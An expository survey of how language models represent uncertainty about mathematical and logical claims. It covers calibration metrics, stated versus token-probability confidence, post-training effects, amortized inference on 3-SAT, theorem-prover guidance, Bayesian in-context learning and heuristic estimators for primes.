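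| Event | Probability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The conjecture is true | 90% | It holds in every case that anyone has checked, and related results support it |
| Someone will publish a correct proof by the end of 2030 | 35% | Known methods seem too weak, and a true statement may have no proof from the usual axioms |
| This model will prove it in its next attempt | 2% | The attempt has a limited budget, and earlier attempts failed |
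| The answer this model just gave, "false", is correct | 10% | The program drew the less likely of the two possible answers |

These numbers constrain one another. A correct proof by 2030 would show that the conjecture is true, so the probability of such a proof (35%) cannot exceed the probability that the conjecture is true (90%). If the model had answered "true", the last probability would have to be 90% instead of 10%. The 2% and the 90% are probabilities of different events, so the gap between them does not make the model incoherent.

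A model can also estimate, before it answers, the chance that its next answer will be right. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict this chance separately. If the model in the table has 90% credence in the conjecture and answers "true" 80% of the time, its next answer has a 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% chance of being correct. A high chance of success doesn't always show knowledge. Owain Evans gave Kadavath and colleagues the example of a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100, which would succeed about three times in four by picking numbers at random.

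Calibration studies usually score the answer the model just gave, because it can be checked against a marking scheme. For a yes-or-no question, the model's confidence in its answer also gives a credence in the claim. A model that is 80% confident in its answer "false" should have 20% credence that the claim is true. For a digit of π, 80% confidence in the answer "7" leaves 20% for the other nine digits but does not determine how that 20% is divided among them.

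### Calibration and ranking

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes how far stated probabilities are from frequencies. The researcher sorts n answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. For each bin b with n_b answers, the researcher compares the average confidence with the fraction correct and then averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |fraction correct in b − average confidence in b|.

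An ECE of 0.05 means an average gap of 5 percentage points, and 0 is perfect.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. Only the order of the probabilities matters, so halving all of them would leave the AUROC unchanged. The two forecasters below do very differently on the two measures.

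| Claim | Outcome | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | 99% | 50% |
| 2 | True | 98% | 50% |
| 3 | False | 95% | 50% |
| 4 | False | 92% | 50% |
| **AUROC** | | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| **ECE** | | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.44 | 0.25 |

Forecaster A ranks the claims perfectly, giving both true claims higher probabilities than both false ones. But all its probabilities fall in the top bin, where they average 96% although only half the claims are true. A user with a record of A's past forecasts could learn that claims given less than about 96% tend to be false, and correct the forecasts accordingly. Forecaster B is perfectly calibrated but gives every claim the same probability, so no rescaling would separate the true claims from the false ones.

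### Stated and token-based confidence

Researchers disagree about whether a stated percentage or a token probability is the better guide, partly because both depend on the prompt. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four question sets. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probability. This probability averaged 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Its AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, compared with 0.70 for the stated percentages, so changing the text reversed which measure ranked the answers better on average. It also changed which measure had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

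Several other studies favor token probabilities. On a multiple-choice test in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found an ECE of 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probabilities, but almost no difference in English. Across 30 models and 10 tasks, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence only weakly matched the models' internal signals on individual answers. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason. A simple formula applied to the numbers inside the networks could extract a well-calibrated estimate of whether an answer was correct, but the stated confidence followed an almost unrelated pattern. A model may therefore contain useful information about its accuracy that its stated percentage leaves out.

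The probability also depends on who appears to have written the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed models the same answer either as their own reply or as part of the user's message. Models were more confident in the answer when it appeared as their own reply, by about 16 points when the researchers read the probability of "true" and 18 points when they asked for a percentage. Who wrote an answer doesn't affect whether a mathematical claim is true, so at least one of the two credences must be wrong.

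### How post-training affects calibration

Developers train a network to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the network learns to predict the tokens of example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes it more likely to give answers like those that human raters or automatic checks reward highly.

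Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions that listed the options by letter. Versions trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the pattern widely known with a plot of confidence against accuracy, which showed that the base model was well calibrated and that post-training made its calibration much worse. The two versions did about equally well on multiple-choice exams, so post-training had worsened calibration without a matching loss of knowledge.

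Later work on open models has confirmed the effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six base models with their post-trained versions on a broad multiple-choice exam. Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points but also raised the ECE by 13 points, and presenting the question as a chat added almost 3 more points. For one small Qwen3 model, the ECE went from 0.04 to 0.24. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a similar rise on 22,267 factual questions, from 0.017 to 0.264 for a Mistral model.

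Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for why base models are calibrated. Suppose that when 70% of a model's sampled answers to a question agree, the agreed answer is right only 60% of the time. A simple correction that made that answer less likely would improve the model's predictions of the training text. Training should already have made any correction this easy to learn. The argument resembles the one for logical inductors, with an easily learned correction in place of a trader. Nakkiran and colleagues prove only parts of it for real networks, and it does not apply to reinforcement learning, which rewards individual answers and pushes the model toward whichever answer scores best.

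Their experiments mostly fit this account. The base version of a Mistral model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a third version, which developers had also trained on pairs of answers with one marked as preferred. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that further supervised fine-tuning restored calibration in a model that had gone through reinforcement learning. The loss of calibration therefore depends on the kind of post-training and can be reversed.

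The explanation requires a model to predict, before it writes anything, how its own answers will be distributed. On mathematics problems, base models were calibrated when they had to answer immediately but not when they reasoned first. With a chain of thought, the most common answer to a grade-school problem was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the 50 samples. The models were therefore underconfident by this measure, although the extra computation had improved their answers.

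### Whether the number is a belief

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) think it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. Even if models have credences, the usual methods may not measure them. Keeling and Street could find no satisfactory rule for converting a token probability, which concerns a word, into a credence, which concerns a claim.

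Suppose a model that has to confirm or deny a claim gives 50% to "Yes", 10% to "Sure", 15% to "No", 20% to "Probably" and 5% to irrelevant words. Counting only "Yes" gives a credence of 50%. Adding "Sure", which means the same, gives 60%. Dividing that by the 75% total for clear answers gives 80%. But this last rule discards "Probably", which also expresses a reasonable attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine the 20% chance of saying it with the rest. Rewording the question can change all these numbers.

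*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) makes a more basic objection to using token probabilities as probabilities of events. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that imitates text will say "heads" as often as people write it, which may be more or less than 60%. A model that tries to predict the next toss correctly should say "heads" every time. Only a model that has to report the probability should produce the number 60%. Wagner and Abend conclude that much of the overconfidence found in studies of post-trained models is not a calibration failure, because the output of a model that guesses well is not meant to match its chance of being right.

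The same argument applies to logical claims. If a model has to say whether the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7, the best answer is "no", which has a 90% chance of being right. A model trained to give correct answers should say "no" almost every time, so its token probability for "yes" could be close to zero even if it would state a credence of 10%. Wagner and Abend therefore recommend asking the model to state its probability. They accept that current models often state poor ones, but think better training can correct this.

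Their argument is strong against taking a post-trained model's token probabilities at face value, but it does not show that these probabilities are useless. In Kim and Kang's experiments, token probabilities ranked answers better than stated percentages did, as long as the researchers read the token probabilities after the original prompt. For base models, Nakkiran and colleagues measured good calibration, which suggests that the text following a question is a correct answer often enough for imitation and accuracy to coincide.

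Smolin and Wilder study models' beliefs through their behavior. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. For each case they used 16 prompts, which asked for probabilities, decisions or bets. They tested whether a single hidden number per case could predict a model's answers to prompts they had held back. For the most capable models, predictions based on this number put pairs of held-back answers in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. In the best models, one stated percentage provided over 90% of this predictive power. Weaker models were harder to predict and often changed their decisions when the same choice was reworded as a bet.

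This is good evidence that a strong model's stated percentage reflects more than the wording of one prompt. It is weaker evidence about logical uncertainty, because none of the three areas involved mathematical claims. A number can also predict a model's decisions without being accurate or coherent with the model's credences in related claims. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein require both accuracy and coherence, along with uniformity and use, for attributing beliefs to a model.

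Researchers can test a model's credences without settling the philosophical dispute, as long as they name the elicitation method. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's credences from the estimators used to measure them. If a model's probabilities for the ten possible values of a digit add up to 140%, either its credences are incoherent or the method measured them badly. Repeating the test with a second method can help show which, because an error caused by the first method should shrink or disappear under the second.

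## Amortized inference: how a network can estimate an answer it has not derived

Amortized inference means training a network on many problems so that it estimates an answer in one quick pass instead of solving each problem afresh. The name comes from accounting, where amortizing a large cost means spreading it over many periods. Here, the large amount of computation done once in training is spread over all later questions. A language model that answers in a single pass has no time to search for a proof, but its credence can still be sensible if training has fitted the network to how often similar claims are true.

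Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, contrasted amortized inference with standard inference algorithms, which keep no record of earlier work and so use as much computation on a repeated question as on a new one. Gershman and Goodman expected people to reuse earlier work. Participants learned that a military officer defects with probability 70% if the officer's superior defects and 30% if the superior stays loyal, and then judged whether particular officers had defected. One hard question contained an easier one as a step. When the easier question came first, a participant's answer to it helped predict the answer to the hard one, with a correlation of 0.28. When the hard question came first, there was no significant correlation.

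These participants reused particular answers, while a trained network learns a general way to estimate answers. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, described doing computation upfront so that a wide range of queries can be answered quickly. A common version uses a recognition network. A simulation picks hidden causes and generates the data they would produce, and the network learns from these pairs to infer causes from data. Ritchie, Horsfall and Goodman, in *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs*, extended the strategy to programming languages that can express any computable probability distribution.

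The same method applies to logic. A researcher generates a million formulas, runs a slow but reliable solver on each, and trains a network to predict the solver's answer from the formula alone.

### Why training can produce sensible credences

Let x be a claim, and let y be 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The network computes some features f(x) of the claim and turns them into a credence q. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average log loss,

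E[−y log q(f(x)) − (1 − y) log(1 − q(f(x)))].

Consider all the claims that share the same features, and suppose a fraction p of them are true. The network has to give them all the same credence q, so their average loss is

L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. The best credence is therefore p, the fraction of claims with those features that are true. For claims that a distant digit of π is a 7, p is about 0.1. A network that answers 10% has an average loss of 0.33 (using natural logarithms), compared with 0.44 for an answer of 30% and 0.41 for 2%.

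The total loss splits into two parts:

average loss = H(y | f(x)) + average of KL(p ‖ q).

H is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the features are known. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from answering q when the right frequency is p. A logical claim determines its answer, so a network with unlimited computation could bring both H and KL to zero. Its credences would then all be 0 or 1, as standard probability theory requires, so any credence in between reflects what the network failed to compute. If x described a coin toss instead, some uncertainty would remain however much the network computed.

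The same result holds for predicting the next item in a sequence. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on runs of coin flips. Each run had its own probability of heads, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. With unlimited data and capacity, a network trained with log loss would learn to make the Bayesian prediction. After 5 heads in 32 flips, the Bayesian probability of heads on the next flip is (5 + 1) / (32 + 2), or about 18%. The researchers had the trained network continue many runs, then used the completed runs to infer its implicit beliefs about the probability of heads. These beliefs closely matched the correct ones, both before any flips and after the 32 flips.

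A language model's training text is a less reliable source of training answers than a solver's output, because predicting a common mathematical mistake can lower the loss just as predicting a theorem can.

### Random 3-SAT

A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. Each condition, or clause, states a value for each of three variables and requires at least one of them to have its stated value, as in "x₁ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₇ is true". The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values meets every clause. Logic alone determines whether such an assignment exists, but finding out can take a long search.

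Suppose a program draws m clauses at random over n variables. Any one assignment meets a random clause with probability 7/8, so the average number of satisfying assignments is

2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ.

A random 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 600 clauses has, on average, about 0.00002 satisfying assignments. At most about one in 49,000 such formulas is therefore satisfiable, and a network can be almost certain of the answer just by counting the clauses. With 300 clauses the average is about five trillion, and nearly every formula is satisfiable.

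The change from one case to the other is sharp. Arguments from statistical physics suggest it happens at about 4.267 clauses per variable, but mathematicians have proved only that it lies between 3.52 and 4.490, according to *Using deep learning to construct stochastic local search SAT solvers* (2023). Near this threshold, the average number of satisfying assignments is a poor guide to whether a formula has any. With 100 variables and 427 clauses, formulas have over 200,000 on average, but about half have none. The average is high because some of the others have enormous numbers of them.

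An estimator that uses only the ratio of clauses to variables should therefore answer close to 100% at a ratio of 3, close to 0% at 6, and 50% at the threshold. Other features can improve the estimate at the threshold without search. In *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2012) classified about 70% of threshold formulas correctly from features that a computer can calculate quickly. They conjectured that a model with only two features would keep beating chance however large the formulas became.

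Neural networks did even better. In *Predicting Propositional Satisfiability via End-to-End Learning*, Cameron, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained networks whose output does not depend on the order of variables and clauses. The networks predicted satisfiability with 84% accuracy on threshold formulas with 600 variables. The best solvers of the time took hours on these formulas, while the networks' running time grew only in proportion to formula size. A credence of 50% at the threshold is therefore sensible for a reasoner that can only count clauses, but not for one that can compute these networks' features.

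Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, built pairs of formulas to keep a network from relying on crude statistics. One formula in each pair was satisfiable and the other was not, and they differed only in whether one variable was negated in one clause. Both had the same ratio of clauses to variables, so the network could not use that ratio to tell them apart. The network, NeuroSAT, passes messages between variables and clauses for a chosen number of rounds. On formulas with 40 variables it was right 85% of the time after 26 rounds, and with more rounds it solved larger formulas than any in its training.

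NeuroSAT answered "unsatisfiable" with low confidence until it found a solution, then switched abruptly to "satisfiable" with high confidence. This difference in confidence was reasonable, because failing to find a solution is weaker evidence than finding one. The network recognized 73% of the satisfiable formulas and 96% of the unsatisfiable ones, so with equal numbers of each, a "satisfiable" answer is right about 95% of the time and an "unsatisfiable" answer about 78% of the time.

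General-purpose language models mostly failed to use even the ratio of clauses to variables. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, gave a range of models random formulas with 75 variables and asked for step-by-step solutions. Most models answered "satisfiable" almost regardless of the ratio. Their accuracy was near 100% at a ratio of 3.5 but fell toward zero at ratios of 5 and above, where counting clauses would have been enough. GPT-5 did answer "satisfiable" less often as the ratio rose, but the decline was too gradual and came at too high a ratio. The prompts asked for a verdict rather than a probability, so a model's credence could in principle have been better than its answers suggest.

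### Where fast estimates fail

The amortization gap is the accuracy lost by using one network for every problem instead of fitting the estimate to each problem separately. A network has a limited number of weights, so a change that improves its estimate for one formula may worsen it for another. In the loss equation, this gap appears as a difference between q and p. More training or a larger network can shrink it, but neither reduces the uncertainty that remains given the features.

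A network may also learn a different rule from the one its training rewards most. In experiments that Aswadi and colleagues reproduced, the training runs came from a fixed list of hidden tasks. The best strategy in training was to memorize the list and work out which task had produced the run. When the list was long enough, the transformers instead behaved as if any task of the same general type were possible, which is worse on the training distribution but better on new tasks.

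An estimator makes larger errors when new problems come from a different source than its training problems. Suppose a programmer picks an assignment, then generates random clauses over 100 variables, keeping only those the assignment satisfies, until there are 600. Every formula made this way is satisfiable. But an estimator trained on ordinary random formulas would give satisfiability a probability near zero, because the ratio of clauses to variables is 6. It would be wrong every time, and its features would contain no sign of the error.

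How well a network's estimates generalize to new problems depends on what it learned. Cameron and colleagues trained a network only on formulas with 100 variables, and it still reached 81% accuracy on formulas with 600. Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT only on random formulas, but it could also solve formulas that encode other puzzles, such as coloring the points of a small graph so that no two connected points share a color. NeuroSAT's message-passing procedure searches for a solution, which remains useful when the formulas differ statistically from those in training.

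### The limits of a single pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits what it can work out before it writes its first token. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) reviews the theory. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a single pass belongs to a class of computations called TC⁰. Circuits for this class have the same number of layers however long the input is, and their number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input's length. Each gate only checks whether enough of its inputs are on.

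2-SAT, a simpler problem with two variables per clause, shows why depth matters. The clause "x₁ is false or x₂ is true" means that if x₁ is true, x₂ must be true. Another clause may then fix the value of x₃, and so on. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable, one such chain leads from true to false and another leads from false to true. An ordinary program follows these chains quickly, but a chain can pass through every variable in the formula, while the network's number of layers stays the same.

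Another theorem in the review shows that a single pass cannot solve 2-SAT in general unless the problem classes L and NL are equal. L contains the problems that a computer can solve with very little working memory, and NL contains those it could solve with equally little memory if it could guess correctly at each step. Everything in TC⁰ is in L, and 2-SAT is among the hardest problems in NL, so a one-pass solution would make the two classes equal.

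A chain of thought raises the limit by storing partial results between passes. With T steps, a transformer can compute anything a circuit with T gates can. The number of steps needed for 2-SAT therefore grows at most polynomially with the size of the formula. Nobody knows whether this is also true for every 3-SAT formula.

Both results concern exact answers to every possible input, so they don't rule out a one-pass estimate that is right 84% of the time. They also don't guarantee that training will find the weights for a correct chain of thought. Hazra and colleagues tested models on 3-SAT with at most ten variables, presenting many of the formulas as menus that had to suit a group of diners. Most models reasoned step by step, but near the threshold their accuracy at finding a solution or reporting that none existed fell to about 10%. DeepSeek R1, which was trained in long reasoning, was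 more accurate near the threshold than the other models were on easy formulas, and it was nearly perfect on 2-SAT. In its text, it tried values, reached contradictions and backtracked.

Zhang and colleagues used matched pairs similar to NeuroSAT's and counted a success only if a model classified both formulas correctly. A model that always answers "satisfiable" gets half of the formulas right but none of the pairs. At 25 variables, GPT-5 got 79% of the pairs right, while most models without special training in reasoning scored below 20%. At 50 variables, GPT-5 fell to 35%, and about four-fifths of its runs timed out. Newer models have overtaken all of these, so the scores are a poor guide to current ability. But the order of the results fits the theory, in that longer and better-organized reasoning extends the range of formulas a model can settle.

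### Learned guidance in theorem provers

Automated theorem provers combine fast estimates with search. A prover starts from a statement and applies steps that replace it with simpler goals. The number of possible sequences grows too fast for the prover to try them all, so a value network scores each unproved goal and the prover concentrates on the promising ones. A proof checker accepts or rejects the result. The developers then retrain the network on the goals the search has settled, which improves its scores for the next round. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, combines a trained network with search in this way and checks its proofs in the language Lean.

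If the training label is 1 when the search finished a proof and 0 when it ran out of time, the best score under log loss is the chance that this prover succeeds within its budget, which can differ from the chance that the goal is true. If 90 of 100 similar goals are true but the search proves only 30, the network should score such a goal at 30%, even though the credence that it is true should be about 90%. Also searching for disproofs would distinguish some false goals from true but difficult ones, but goals that the search neither proves nor disproves would still have no label for whether they are true.

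A prover could also work directly from credences in mathematical claims, as *On Learning to Prove* (Huang, 2019) proposes. The design lists every description of the world that statements of a given complexity can give, and spreads probability over these descriptions. Some contain hidden contradictions, and a two-player game trains the credences by testing for them. Huang deliberately let logically equivalent statements have different probabilities during training, because a system that always gave them equal probabilities would already need a prover. The design is impractical as it stands, since even a small example with one relation between two objects has 2⁵¹² possible descriptions.

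### Is learning from a prompt Bayesian?

A language model can also pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and many have argued that it approximates Bayesian inference. If so, a model that read a list of settled cases of a conjecture could raise its credence in the next case by about the right amount.

The martingale property, that the expected future credence equals the present one, gives a way to test the idea. After 5 heads in 32 flips, the Bayesian prediction for another head is 6/34. One more flip would change it to 7/35 after a head or 6/35 after a tail. Weighted by their probabilities, these average

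(6/34) × (7/35) + (28/34) × (6/35) = 6/34,

so a Bayesian that imagines the next flip before predicting the one after it gains nothing on average.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) showed models 50 flips of a biased coin and let them generate more. In runs of 25 new flips, most models kept the martingale property about as well as a Bayesian reference model, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more frequent in runs of 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed in a task about patients' symptoms, written in ordinary language. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

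This rules out exact Bayesian inference, but an approximation could fail the longer tests because small errors add up. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of going wrong within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues used short runs partly for this reason, which makes it harder to attribute the failures on the bell-curve numbers to accumulated error.

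Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept the negative result but argue that the size of the error matters more. Transformers often change their predictions when the same examples appear in a different order, which no exact Bayesian would do with coin flips. The researchers measured how much such faults increase log loss. After 256 examples, and with a small correction to avoid extreme probabilities, the log loss of two Qwen2.5 models was between 0.011 and 0.039 bits per prediction higher than that of the Bayesian answer. The models were also closer to that answer than to repeating the observed frequencies, especially after few examples.

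A loss of 0.02 bits is what a forecaster would incur by giving 58% to heads on a fair coin. A trader who sold that forecaster tickets for 58 cents, each paying $1 on heads, would gain 8 cents per ticket on average. A model can therefore predict nearly as well as a Bayesian, by the measure used in training, and still be easy to exploit.

Later work also found that failures can be temporary. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then leveled off. Placing a few independently sampled answers in the prompt removed most of the shift. A stable average is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient, because individual sequences can still move predictably in opposite directions.

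Behaving like a Bayesian reasoner does not show that a model's mechanism is Bayesian. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) tested models on made-up words such as "wudsy", which might mean "blue or small, but not both". The models matched people's learning at least as well as the best Bayesian account did, but they differed from it in the rules they seemed to infer.

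A bolder suggestion is that in-context learning approximates Solomonoff induction, which predicts a sequence by averaging over all programs that could have produced it. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight. Without special training, GPT-2 models predict the outputs of short random programs far better than simple statistical methods do. But the larger models do not consistently outperform the smaller ones, which is surprising if scale brings models closer to Solomonoff induction.

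Exact Bayesian inference and Solomonoff induction both describe learning from data with unlimited computation, so neither would settle whether a model handles logical uncertainty well. An exact Bayesian knows every consequence of each hypothesis, and Solomonoff induction needs the output of every program, including those that would run longer than any computer could. The theories have a narrower use when a prompt lists settled mathematical cases. These cases serve as data, and a model that learns well from data can extend the pattern to cases it cannot compute.

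### Trained networks and logical inductors

Like a trained network, a logical inductor estimates whether a claim is true before it is proved, using how similar claims turned out. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues is far too slow for practical use, while a trained network needs only one pass per sentence. But the inductor eventually finds every pattern that an efficient trader could use. Training on log loss pushes the network only to be accurate on average over its training problems, and its features limit how accurate it can be.

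Log loss also scores each claim separately, so it allows a network to give different credences to equivalent claims whose features differ. Zhang and colleagues translated 3-SAT formulas into equivalent questions about graphs and about packing boxes. Most models gave matching answers for more than 80% of the formulas and inconsistent answers for the rest. Some of the agreement may come from models answering "satisfiable" to everything.

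The biggest difference between a network and a logical inductor is that the network stops learning from its errors when training ends. A logical inductor's probabilities are market prices, so a trader who keeps buying theorems at 30 cents eventually drives the price up. A network with frozen weights that assigns 30% to each new theorem in a sequence will keep assigning 30%. It may raise its credence if the prompt lists enough of the earlier claims and their proofs, but the correction is lost when a new conversation starts without that list. Retraining on the proofs would fix the error permanently, as it does in a theorem prover. A network is therefore closer to a logical inductor when combined with a process that keeps finding proofs and retraining it.

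## Digits, primes and program outputs

Digits, primes and program outputs are convenient for testing a model's credences. A tester can calculate in advance what a limited reasoner should believe, then check the truth by computer. Suppose a fraction p of similar claims are true and a reasoner gives each of them credence q. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term remains even if the reasoner gives the best possible answer, q = p. For the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, p is 0.1, so the best expected score is 0.09. The second term is the amount a poor credence adds to the expected score.

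A random 100-digit number has about a 1 in 230 chance of being prime, or 0.43%. Learning that 2, 3, 5 and 7 do not divide it raises the chance. The fraction of whole numbers that pass all four checks is

1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 × 6/7 = 8/35,

and every 100-digit prime passes them. The credence should therefore rise by a factor of 35/8, or 4.375, to about 1.9%. Checking all 25 primes below 100 would raise it only to about 3.6%.

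The Brier score barely distinguishes between credences this small. On random 100-digit numbers, a model that always answers 0% has an expected score of 0.00434, against 0.00432 for one that always gives the correct 0.43%. Log loss separates the two sharply, because it gives an infinite penalty to a 0% credence in a number that is prime. A tester can also compare the model's credence directly with the calculated probability.

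### The presumption of independence

The 1 in 230 figure comes from assuming that divisibility by one prime is unrelated to divisibility by another. A prime p divides one whole number in p, and a number is prime if no smaller prime divides it, so under this assumption the chance of being prime is the product of (1 − 1/p) over all smaller primes. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, use this product to derive the rule that a number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x.

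They call the guess behind it the presumption of independence. A reasoner who has estimates for P(A) and P(B), but knows nothing about how A and B are related, should estimate P(A and B) as P(A) × P(B) and revise this estimate after finding a connection. The mathematician Terence Tao had described the same rule in a 2012 blog post.

The independence assumption is not exactly right even for primes. Multiplying the factors for all primes up to 10¹⁰⁰ gives a probability of about 0.24%. Every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so stopping at 10⁵⁰ should give the same answer, but it gives 0.49%. The answers differ because divisibility by very large primes is not independent. For example, two different primes above 10⁵⁰ cannot both divide a 100-digit number.

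Twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2, show how a reasoner can correct such an estimate. Near 10¹⁰⁰, the presumption of independence gives a chance of 1/230², or about 1 in 53,000, that x and x + 2 are both prime. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other corrections lower the estimate, so all the known corrections together raise it by only about 30%, to roughly 1 in 40,000.

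The same first step gives a probability of 1 in 53,000 that x and x + 1 are both prime, although one of them is always even. It also assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many such pairs of primes, when the only one is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues distinguish uncertainty due to chance from the risk that the reasoner has overlooked a connection. These probabilities include only the first. A sensible credence has to allow for both, so it should be less extreme than the calculated probability.

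The presumption can also give a credence in a single claim that nobody can check by search. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into a string of 256 bits. Does any 256-bit input produce an output of all zeros? If each of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs independently has a chance of 2⁻²⁵⁶, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁵⁶)^(2²⁵⁶) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

### Heuristic estimators

Christiano and colleagues want to make this reasoning as precise as proof. A proof checker takes a claim and a proposed proof, and accepts the proof only if every step is valid. Christiano and colleagues propose a heuristic estimator, an efficient program that takes a claim and a set of arguments and always returns a best guess. It needs to handle several arguments at once because a new argument can undermine an old one.

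They list six properties that a good estimator should have. It should leave constants unchanged, and its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates. It should respect proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments, and give the same answer when someone repeats or reorders the arguments. It should also estimate the product of two quantities by multiplying its estimates of each, unless an argument gives a reason to think the quantities are related. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties.

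Even for small logical circuits, it is difficult to estimate the probability of an output. In one example from Christiano and colleagues, a circuit with three random input bits outputs 1 if exactly one of two intermediate values is 1. Assuming independence at every step gives each intermediate value a 3/8 chance of being 1, and the output a chance of 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or 47%. The true probability is 25%, because the two values are correlated through a shared input. Tracking such correlations improves the estimates, but the best general method they found often produced probabilities below 0 or above 1.

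A valid argument can also make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and a reasoner with no further information estimates their sum as 0. A proof that A is 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2. Someone who chooses which valid arguments to present can therefore mislead even a good estimator.

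*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, which resembles the martingale property.

Logical induction does not fill this role because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, a logical inductor would not change its credence in the twin prime conjecture when first given the argument from independence. It would eventually learn to rely on such arguments after they had predicted well. A language model has the advantage of training on textbooks that contain many of these arguments, but it may still fail to apply them to a new number.

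### Confidence in arithmetic

CalibratedMath, the best-known early test of a model's confidence in mathematics, contains 21 types of arithmetic question. Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced it in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022). They trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions to state its confidence as a percentage after each answer. The target percentage was GPT-3's accuracy on similar questions, such as additions with the same number of digits. They then tested the model on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208".

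They compared the stated percentages with the token probability of the answer itself, without extra training, and with the probability of the word "True" after the answer, from a version of GPT-3 trained to judge its own answers. A baseline used the same probability for every question. The calibration error in the table is an average gap like the ECE, but each bin has the same number of questions.

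| Method | Brier score, several right answers | Calibration error, several right answers | Brier score, multiply and divide | Calibration error, multiply and divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Same probability every time | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

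Stated percentages were clearly best on the questions with several right answers. These questions were a hard test because GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on them and only 21% on the training questions. But on multiplication and division, stated percentages were no better than the baseline. GPT-3 had learned something about which types of question it usually got right, which is a reasonable basis for a credence. However, a target based on the type of question can be wrong for an individual question. Lin and colleagues note that this method might assign low confidence to 10 × 10 = 100 because two-digit multiplication was generally hard for GPT-3.

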